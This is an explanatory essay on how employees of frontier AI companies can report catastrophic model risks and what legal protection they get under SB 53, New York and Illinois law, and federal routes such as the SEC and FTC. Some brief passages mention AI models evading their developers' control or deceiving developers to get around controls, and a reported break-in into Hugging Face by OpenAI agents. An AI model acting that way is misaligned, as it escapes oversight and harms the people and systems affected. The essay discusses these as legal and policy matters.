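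The act prohibits a company from having or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that allows managers to retaliate, but it doesn't directly prohibit the retaliation. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats this as an ordinary ban on retaliation, and a court may well agree. Connecticut's attorney general enforces these provisions and can seek a court order or a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Davis Polk notes that employees in California can sue for themselves.

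### Why report internally first

The people who can best judge a strange test result usually work at the company that ran the test, and they have the model, the raw data and the computing power to repeat it. When an engineer reports a concern internally, a colleague might find in an afternoon that she made a mistake, or suggest a better safeguard if she is right. She also does not have to send trade secrets, or instructions for misusing a model, outside the company.

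Evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly major lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at encouraging people to speak up. The study also measured success by fines and lawsuits, so it shows most about companies that can face them. An internal warning about a lawful release doesn't help a frontier developer avoid fines or lawsuits.

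### How an internal report can fail

The person who receives the report may be responsible for the problem. The Institute for Law & AI worries about channels supervised by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint, or by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company. SB 53's exception for accused officers and directors covers only the quarterly report and does not stop an accused executive from supervising the channel. It also applies only when the employee alleges "wrongdoing". If she reports a dangerous but lawful decision, the company must share the report with the executives who made it.

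An anonymous reporter is easier to identify when few people know the facts. A company might have hundreds of safety staff, but only four who saw a particular test. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, but the details in a report can reveal who wrote it even without metadata. Limiting the channel to covered employees further reduces the number of possible reporters, and the Institute notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. Reporters could leave out details to protect themselves, but a vague report is easier to dismiss.

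AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research by Kohn and others that attributes over 90% of federal corporate retaliation cases to internal whistleblowers. The warning may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it. If most whistleblowers report internally, most retaliation cases will involve them even when reporting outside is just as dangerous. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern is sound either way.

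A company can also ignore a warning without anyone outside finding out. SB 53 doesn't require it to send internal reports to the state, and none of the six AI companies on AIWI's campaign page publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them. The monthly updates help because they let the reporter see when nothing is happening and decide whether to report elsewhere.

### When no regulator stands behind the channel

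At a nuclear plant or an airline, an inspector might later ask to see a safety warning, which gives even an unsympathetic manager a reason to act on it. A manager at a frontier AI company faces no such inspection over a warning about a lawful release, so the employee who raised it has to persuade the company or make it worry about what will happen if she tells someone else.

She therefore has the best chance when the people in charge don't know what she knows. AIWI suggests that insiders ask themselves how likely senior management is to be unaware of the issue, and whether fixing it would suit the company's commercial interests. Both answers are discouraging in version A, where the company knows the test result and wants to release the model.

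SB 53 would probably protect the engineer in version A if she told her manager and her belief in the danger was reasonable. At a large developer, she could also use the anonymous channel. But under a policy like OpenAI's, Compliance could close the matter after finding that the right people had made the decision with enough information. Her report has the best chance of working if "the company knows" means only that a few executives know. Directors may have seen a reassuring summary, or nothing at all. She should put the release date at the top of her report and ask Compliance to send it to the board's safety committee at once, because the next quarterly report may come too late.

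In version B, the false public statement gives her more leverage. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company repeats the claim after its lawyers have read her report, it will find it much harder to rely on that exception. Her report would also count as a misconduct report under OpenAI's policy because it alleges a violation of law, so an investigator would normally take it up.

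The lawyers would then have good reason to want the statement corrected. A large frontier developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before it deploys a new model, so it can't safely say nothing. It can redact details to protect public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Executives who were willing to launch the model with a false reassurance might hesitate if they had to publish an honest account of the test.

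## Reporting to a state attorney general or other state office

If the company's leaders read the engineer's report and keep the release date, the nearest officials she can turn to are California's. Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee in any industry who tells "a government or law enforcement agency" about a breach of federal, state or local law, if she has reasonable cause to believe it happened. The section doesn't limit her to agencies with jurisdiction over the company, so she shouldn't lose protection by picking the wrong office. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that the section also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an investigation or hearing.

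An employee who wins a case under section 1102.5 can recover damages and, since a 2020 amendment, her legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the California Supreme Court settled which standard applies to these claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

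The section has two gaps that matter for AI. It leaves out contractors, and it doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 fills part of the second gap by adding section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The section protects a covered employee who warns that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Outside the company, she can report to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority". A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop her, according to the statutory text on FindLaw, so a confidentiality agreement shouldn't block the report.

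Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's attorney general or the US attorney general. It much more likely means California's, because the US attorney general is already a federal authority and the law would have no reason to list that office separately.

Who counts as a covered employee is less clear, because the definition depends on responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that one such incident is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when it causes loss of property. A broad reading therefore covers everyone in information security, while a narrow one covers only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk. The engineer should qualify under either reading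 because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a product manager who sees her results by chance might not.

Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, board members and company officers. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers removed them in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that the sponsors wanted a balance. Trade secrets are a fair reason to limit what people can tell a newspaper, but a much weaker reason to stop an outside tester from talking to the attorney general, who can keep the information confidential.

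SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The Public Press also describes the law as protecting employees only after harm has occurred, except where they predict a mass-casualty event, but such predictions are most of what the law is meant to protect. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees are covered and what companies must report to the state. It doesn't limit what a covered employee can warn about.

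What she could recover if the company punished her is not entirely clear. Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensation, while the Institute expects a successful retaliation suit to bring damages. The law is clearer about injunctions. A court can quickly order the company to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal. That could matter a great deal to staff on work visas. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that non-citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce and that an employer can retaliate through visa sponsorship.

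Because of the doubt about damages, an employee with evidence of both a danger and a violation should report both. Reporting the violation adds the protection of section 1102.5, which has established remedies.

### More than 50 people, in one incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

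- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If the engineer warns that her model could help someone release a pathogen, whether her warning qualifies depends on how many people she expects the release to hurt and how it would hurt them.

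| What she foresees | Is it a catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One release kills 40 people | No | 40 is below the threshold |
| One release kills 40 people and seriously injures 20 | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, which makes 60 |
| One release kills 60 people | Yes | More than 50 in a single incident |
| Three unconnected attackers each kill 20 people | Probably not | The total is 60, but no incident exceeds 50 |
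| A 10% chance of one release that kills 400 people | Perhaps | The incident is large enough, but the 10% chance must be "material" |

The first and last rows both have 40 expected deaths, since one is a release certain to kill 40 people and the other is a 10% chance of killing 400. The first can never qualify but the last might, because under the law, the size of an incident is separate from its likelihood. The engineer needs good grounds to believe that a single incident could hurt more than 50 people and that the chance is real. She doesn't need to calculate the expected harm, and the definition gives no percentage at which a risk becomes material.

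The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, overstated the burden when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause that much damage. But the Institute is right that the threshold of more than 50 deaths could deter whistleblowers. It calls the threshold unprecedented and points out that an employee who foresees 49 deaths has no right under this provision to warn the state.

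The required number of victims may not matter much for biological weapons, because few people who believe a model could help spread a dangerous pathogen would expect only 40 victims. The single-incident rule seems more likely to exclude serious cases, such as a model that helps many criminals do moderate harm in different cities.

The law also leaves out some large harms. As the Institute reads it, a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however many people it hurts. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The engineer's employer could use that last exclusion to argue that its model only repeats textbooks. She should record what the model added, such as correcting a mistake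 that a textbook would not have caught.

These limits don't apply to reports that the company broke the law. Under section 1102.5, any employee with reasonable cause to believe it did can report it, regardless of the number of possible victims.

### Two offices with different information

In California, covered employees send warnings to the attorney general, while companies report to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell OES about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send OES regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

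OES receives the companies' own accounts, but it isn't on SB 53's list of those an employee can warn about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute finds this odd. If the engineer in version A sent her test result to OES, SB 53 would not protect her. Section 1102.5 wouldn't either, because she has no violation to report.

According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, OES must also provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The engineer's test result is not such an incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and none has occurred yet. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

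An employee who learned that a model had done this could have a strong case to take to OES or the attorney general. If the company missed the deadline for reporting the incident, it broke the law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who told either office. The Institute suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again by mistake.

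OES can compare an insider's account with what the company told it, but it has no clear power to make the company change its practices. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch say they believe OES can specify in detail what companies must include in their risk assessments. If they are right, OES could respond to a warning about one model by asking every large developer about the same danger, which would also help hide who gave the warning. In early 2026, OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

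The attorney general has more power, since that office can investigate and sue companies. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer, down from $10 million before late amendments to the bill. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the transparency rules, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

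The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline, as the Labor Code requires. The hotline serves every industry, and his office must refer calls to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". This works for complaints about unpaid wages, which an existing agency handles. It is less clear where the office would refer a call about a lawful but dangerous AI model. An employee who wants the attorney general's own staff to handle her warning would do better to have a lawyer deliver it to them directly.

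SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general can't publish details that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. But the law doesn't require either office to accept anonymous reports or to keep a whistleblower's name from the company during an investigation.

Both offices need people who can understand a report about an AI model. In a survey that Ganz and Koch cite, every frontier company employee who responded was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The result may mean little, because Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents and the survey was run by AIWI, which Koch founded. California has begun to hire. The attorney general's office announced it was looking for an AI expert and has been building an "AI oversight, accountability and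 regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, has since joined OES. *Trust but Verify* treats how California should sort incoming information about AI incidents as a choice the state still has to make.

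### When the company has broken no law

The Institute's most serious criticism is that the attorney general has "no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation". Under SB 53, covered employees can tell him about dangers that break no law, but his job is to enforce laws. He can read the engineer's report in version A and ask the company to wait, but it is unclear what he could do if the company declines.

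SB 53's defenders can reasonably reply that the law also creates duties that a company is likely to breach if it handles a serious danger badly. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must obey the rules on risk summaries, incident reports and false statements.

The company's framework matters most here because its commitments are legally binding, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains in its guide to these laws. Suppose the framework promises that the company won't release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons until its safeguards can withstand jailbreaking. Releasing the engineer's model would then break that promise and therefore the law. The attorney general could act, and any employee could report the breach. The engineer should read the framework closely before she concludes that she is in version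 A.

But the company writes the framework. If it commits executives only to "consider" a dangerous test result, they can consider it and still release the model. Ganz and Koch point out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to act on a risk before harm occurs, even if harm is likely. The reply therefore works against careless or dishonest companies, but not against one that makes few promises, publishes the bad result and releases the model anyway.

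Probably few companies would want to do that openly, so a version A report has some indirect value. The attorney general will already have the engineer's test result when the company publishes its risk summary for the new model. If the company plays down the danger in the summary, he can start an investigation that day. Without her report, he might never learn that the summary was misleading.

She should be careful about documents, however, because the federal immunity for trade secrets doesn't apply in version A. SB 53 bars the company from retaliating or enforcing a contract against her, but courts haven't settled whether that would defeat a trade secret claim over copied files. Describing the danger in writing is safer than handing over the files.

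Version B is much easier because the company has published a false statement about catastrophic risk, which gives her a violation to report. She can take it to the attorney general, OES or any other government agency, and so can a colleague whose job has nothing to do with safety. She also has evidence that executives knew the result, which would undercut any claim that the company acted in good faith.

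The attorney general could then sue, but the penalty alone might not change the company's plans, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. He may get further with general consumer protection law, which state attorneys general have mostly relied on in AI cases, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In January 2026, for example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. He could make such a firm demand because the conduct was already illegal; California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites both criminal and civil law.

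### New York

New York already protects people who report dangers that break no law, under a general statute, Labor Law section 740. It covers employees and contractors who reasonably believe that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute notes that a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough, so a danger to 40 people would qualify, as would a danger to 60 people spread across separate incidents.

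Section 740 protects an employee who reports to a supervisor or a public body, but before going to a public body she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The engineer in version A could probably use one of these exceptions if she worked in New York.

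Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law "the high-water mark" among the states. But New York's older law is better for an outside tester, or for an employee worried about a danger to 40 people.

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office offers a secure portal for confidential complaints. Worried employees now have a specific place to send a report and an official who has publicly asked for it, which a statute can't give them.

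Her powers are narrower than her invitation. Mondaq lists the laws that her office has said it could use:

- the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security;
- the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking;
- its broad civil authority over privacy and other violations of law;
- the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, from 1 January 2027.

Each of these depends on somebody breaking a rule. The New York attorney general's portal may take a report about a lawful release, and section 740 of the state's Labor Law may protect the person who sends it, but Attorney General Letitia James would still need a violation to act on, much as Attorney General Rob Bonta would in California.

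The RAISE Act will give James another law to enforce, and she can sue companies that don't comply. It resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks, and it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. Those reports will go to a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) and METR. Whistleblower Network News described an earlier version of the bill that had its own penalties for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. New York now relies on its existing whistleblower law, section 740, to protect AI staff, who may be no worse off because that law is so broad.

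On 17 November James announced a special unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and advise the rest of her office on technology. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will be part of her Economic Justice Division. Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. James was still recruiting its lawyers in late November.

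If the California engineer used the New York portal, section 1102.5 would probably protect her in version B, because it covers reports of violations to government agencies and isn't limited to California's. In version A she would be taking a serious risk. The attorney general on SB 53's list is almost certainly California's, and section 740 is a New York employment law that may not cover someone who works in California.

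### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of a covered employee. According to METR, these employees can report a danger to the same kinds of recipients as in California, and reports to the attorney general go mainly through an existing workplace rights hotline. Illinois also names its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as recipients.

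That addition removes the oddity in California's law. In Illinois, an employee can report a danger that breaks no law to the same emergency agency that receives the companies' incident reports. The attorney general receives those reports too, so either office can compare the employee's account with the company's.

SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect anyone who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. That provision doesn't specify who must receive the report, so METR thinks it might even protect a disclosure to the press.

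From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and send a redacted copy of the audit to both Illinois offices, which can then check employees' reports against it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The duty to publish a framework also begins only in 2028, so during 2027 an employee in Illinois can report a danger but can't yet report it as a violation of the state's framework rules.

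### What states have done so far

State officials have shown they will act after a public incident. In August 2026, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

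These cases are an encouraging sign that states are willing to confront a large AI company. They are much weaker evidence of how an official would treat a private warning, because the break-in was already public and had a victim. It is also hard to tell whether any state has acted on an AI insider's report, because a confidential tip could lead to an investigation the public never hears about, and California keeps covered employees' reports out of its public records.

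An employee in California who wants a secure channel like New York's should have her lawyer ask the attorney general's office what it offers for AI reports before she sends anything. Neither the general hotline nor the OES incident-reporting mechanism is meant for a worrying test result from an unreleased model.

California may later give its officials more power to act on such a report. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for new AI safety laws, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If legislators turned those standards into binding limits on what a company can release, the attorney general might be able to go to court over version A before the model came out.

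## Reporting to a federal agency

SB 53 protects a covered employee in California who warns "a federal authority" of a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify which authority. Congress hasn't made any agency responsible for frontier AI safety. The employee therefore has to pick an agency created for another purpose and show that her concern also involves a misled investor, a deceived customer, an export or a crime.

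An employee's choice of federal agency makes little difference to her protection under SB 53, but it largely determines whether anyone can act on her report. In a state without a similar law, she would depend on federal statutes, and a poor choice could also leave her unprotected.

### The SEC and misled investors

A company that sells shares, even a private one, must not deceive investors about anything important to their decision. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a privately held blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology.

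Version B could therefore interest the SEC if investors were likely to rely on the false safety statement. The engineer should explain why the danger matters financially. For example, an attack using the model could bring ruinous lawsuits or force the company to withdraw its main product. In version A she has no false statement to report, so she would have to find something the company told investors that her test contradicts.

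The SEC can demand documents and testimony, impose fines and ask a court to stop a company from misleading investors. It can't block a model's release on safety grounds. A company that honestly disclosed a model's dangers to its investors would have met most of its obligations under securities law.

According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic warned investors before selling shares to the public that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a broad warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risk. But the federal appeals court that covers California has held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. An employee who knew that a model had already escaped its controls could therefore argue that a document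 is misleading if it says only that a model might escape.

Dodd-Frank protects an employee who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC before the employer retaliates, whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. She can report anonymously through a lawyer. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she may receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

### What a stock-market listing changes

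Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley is more useful to someone who wants to report fraud to a manager or to a different federal agency, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities. Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). An Anthropic employee who reports investor fraud to her manager can now use section 806. Before the listing, she would probably have had to rely on state law.

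AI staff at Google DeepMind and Meta already worked for publicly traded groups. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI appears to still be privately held, so its staff can't count on section 806.

Section 806 might still protect employees of private AI companies. As *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the section also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. OpenAI supplies many listed companies. But *Lawson* concerned firms that managed mutual funds, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a software supplier whose alleged fraud has nothing to do with its customers' shareholders.

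Once a company is listed, its safety promises also reach investors. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as much time as it needed in training and releasing its models to be sure they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a listed company made that promise and then rushed out a model that had failed the company's own tests, an employee could tell the SEC that the promise had misled investors.

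The company would probably argue that it meant the promise when it made it, or that the wording was too general for an investor to rely on, and courts often accept these arguments. A specific claim, such as "no model we release has failed our biological weapons test", would be much easier to prove false. Before deciding that she is in version A, the engineer should search both the company's safety framework and its share-sale documents for specific claims like that.

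### OpenAI's agreements and Rule 21F-17

An employee with a strong case for the SEC may still believe that her contract forbids her to report to the agency. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It expressly forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication.

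In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI's ban on criticising the company made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

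The complaint also reached Congress. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, says he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements. A year later, the office still called the restrictions "alleged", which was correct because a complaint doesn't establish what happened.

The SEC has used the rule against similar terms at other companies. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement, even though the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards. So neither OpenAI's private status nor the lack of a silenced employee would have been a good defence.

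The rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities violations. A contract that stopped the engineer from telling a biosecurity official about version A wouldn't breach it. In California, SB 53 would block such a contract if she were a covered employee, but an employee elsewhere might have no equivalent protection.

### The FTC and false safety claims

The FTC can act against deceptive practices without showing that the deception mattered to investors. If the company in version B advertised its model as safe after a test had shown serious danger, the engineer would have a straightforward complaint to make.

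The FTC is also already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it subpoenaed both companies for documents about recent AI security incidents and their safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Lau and colleagues report. A good time to send a tip is during an open investigation, because FTC staff are already working on the subject and can compel the company to hand over documents.

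Investigators may not know which documents to ask for. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An employee who had written such a warning could give investigators its date and recipients without copying any files.

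Her protection, however, depends on her state and on whether her employer is a listed company. The FTC Act has no general clause protecting private-sector employees who report to the agency. In California, section 1102.5 would cover a report of deception, and SB 53 could cover a report of the danger itself. Section 806 protects reports to federal regulatory agencies, including the FTC, so it would help her at a listed company if she reasonably believed the deception was one of the frauds it covers. An employee of an unlisted company in a state with weak laws might have no protection.

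The FTC might be able to act in version A because it can also pursue "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Helping a terrorist make a pathogen threatens injury that victims can't avoid. But the company would argue that an attack was unlikely, that the model's benefits were enormous, and that the victims weren't necessarily its consumers. The unfairness argument appears to be untested in this setting, and an employee can't count on the FTC using it to win a court order in the weeks before a launch.

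The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of ordinary deception. It can obtain an order and fine the company if it later breaks it. In data security cases, these orders have often required a protective programme and regular outside assessments for 20 years. A similar order about AI testing would come too late for version B, but the next employee to find a suppressed test result might be able to report a breach of a federal order.

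### The Commerce Department and export controls

In June 2026, the federal government imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals. They can also affect American customers, presumably because a company that can't screen out foreign users may have to close a service to everyone.

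This makes the Commerce Department, which administers these controls, the most interesting federal recipient for version A. It can act even if the company has broken no rule. If officials believed the engineer's test result, they could impose a new restriction before the model was released, whereas the SEC and FTC would first have to find a false statement.

But the June episode also shows how uncertain this power is. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know its legal basis, and the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued. Commerce rescinded the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A company could also try to comply with such controls by serving only verified Americans, which would not stop a domestic attacker.

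An employee may worry about how officials would use her report, since she can't control what happens to it after she sends it. Anthropic, for example, is fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, and has warned investors to expect "disproportionate government scrutiny". One of its engineers could reasonably worry that the Pentagon would use a safety warning against the company in that dispute. It would be unfortunate if this kept a serious warning from the department best able to use it.

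California's SB 53 should protect a covered employee who reports a dangerous model to the Commerce Department, because the department is a federal authority. The main export control statute doesn't appear to offer private employees a general protection, so someone outside California who makes the same report may be relying on little more than the department's discretion.

### The Justice Department and crimes

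Federal prosecutors have search warrants and grand juries, and their targets can go to prison, but they can only prosecute crimes. Releasing a model knowing that some unknown customer might misuse it is unlikely to be a crime, because crimes of assisting someone usually require knowledge of what that person is doing. Version A therefore gives prosecutors very little basis for a case.

Version B might give them more. If executives lied to get investors' money, they may have committed fraud. If they also told federal officials the same lie, they may have committed a separate crime, because it is illegal to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. This could matter more now that the government asks companies to submit advanced models for review. Lau, Frame and Lennett describe a June executive order that invites developers to submit a model up to 30 days before releasing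 it to trusted partners. Companies can decline, but a company that accepts can't lawfully lie about its tests.

A false safety claim made to win a federal contract could also fall under the False Claims Act, which protects contractors as well as employees from retaliation and lets them share in any money the government recovers.

A criminal statute also protects anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. An employer who retaliates can face up to ten years in prison. Gitau and colleagues note that the statute is narrow. It doesn't cover a report to Congress, for example. The requirement that the information be truthful is also a problem for an employee who is honestly mistaken. Only prosecutors can bring charges, which may frighten an employer but won't get a fired employee her job back.

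### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

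An employee could send version A to the task force, but public accounts of its launch describe no channel for insiders' reports and no power to delay a model. SB 53 might still protect a report there, because its phrase "a federal authority" is probably broad enough to include the task force. Relying on Section 806 is riskier, because a task force that writes an assessment may be neither a regulatory nor a law enforcement agency. An employee who wants the task force to see her information would be safer reporting to the FTC, whose chairman can pass it on.

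The White House accord is no better as a reporting route. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed with Trump to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The published outline does not describe how an employee could reach the auditors or the official Trump said he would appoint to oversee the accord.

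Auditors could still be useful recipients of reports because they can check an engineer's account against the company's records. Companies could give auditors a confidential address for receiving reports now, without any new law. Protecting whistleblowers would be harder, because it isn't clear that an outside auditor counts as someone "working for the employer" under section 806.

An employee might also hesitate because the president dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September and pledged that his administration would not hinder the industry. Career officials might still take a specific test result seriously, but his remarks give her a good reason to ask a lawyer who at the agency would read her report first.

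### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The bill would bar employers from punishing a current or former employee or contractor for reporting to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor. It would also protect a report to another colleague if the employee reasonably believed that this person had authority to deal with the problem, whereas Section 806 protects such a report only if the colleague actually had that authority.

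The bill applies to employers generally, so coverage would not depend on whether OpenAI had listed its shares or how much computing power a company had used. An employee also wouldn't need to meet SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

The bill may even protect some reports to state officials, because it omits the word "Federal" that Section 806 puts before "regulatory or law enforcement agency." Gitau and colleagues evidently don't think the omission is enough, because they want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general expressly. That would be wise, since few employees would want to test in court whether the bill covers such reports.

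Three kinds of information would qualify:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal, or otherwise acquire, state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The security provision could protect an engineer who finds that a foreign government could copy a model's weights, even if nobody has taken them yet. The violation provision covers only federal law. An employee who knew that her company had missed California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident couldn't rely on it, even though meeting that deadline is one of the few AI-specific duties companies have. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the provision to state laws that relate to AI.

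### When has a company failed to respond?

The engineer in version A would depend on the provision about dangers. It has no minimum number of victims, so a danger to 40 people could qualify. But she would have to connect the danger to an inadequate response by the company, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response.

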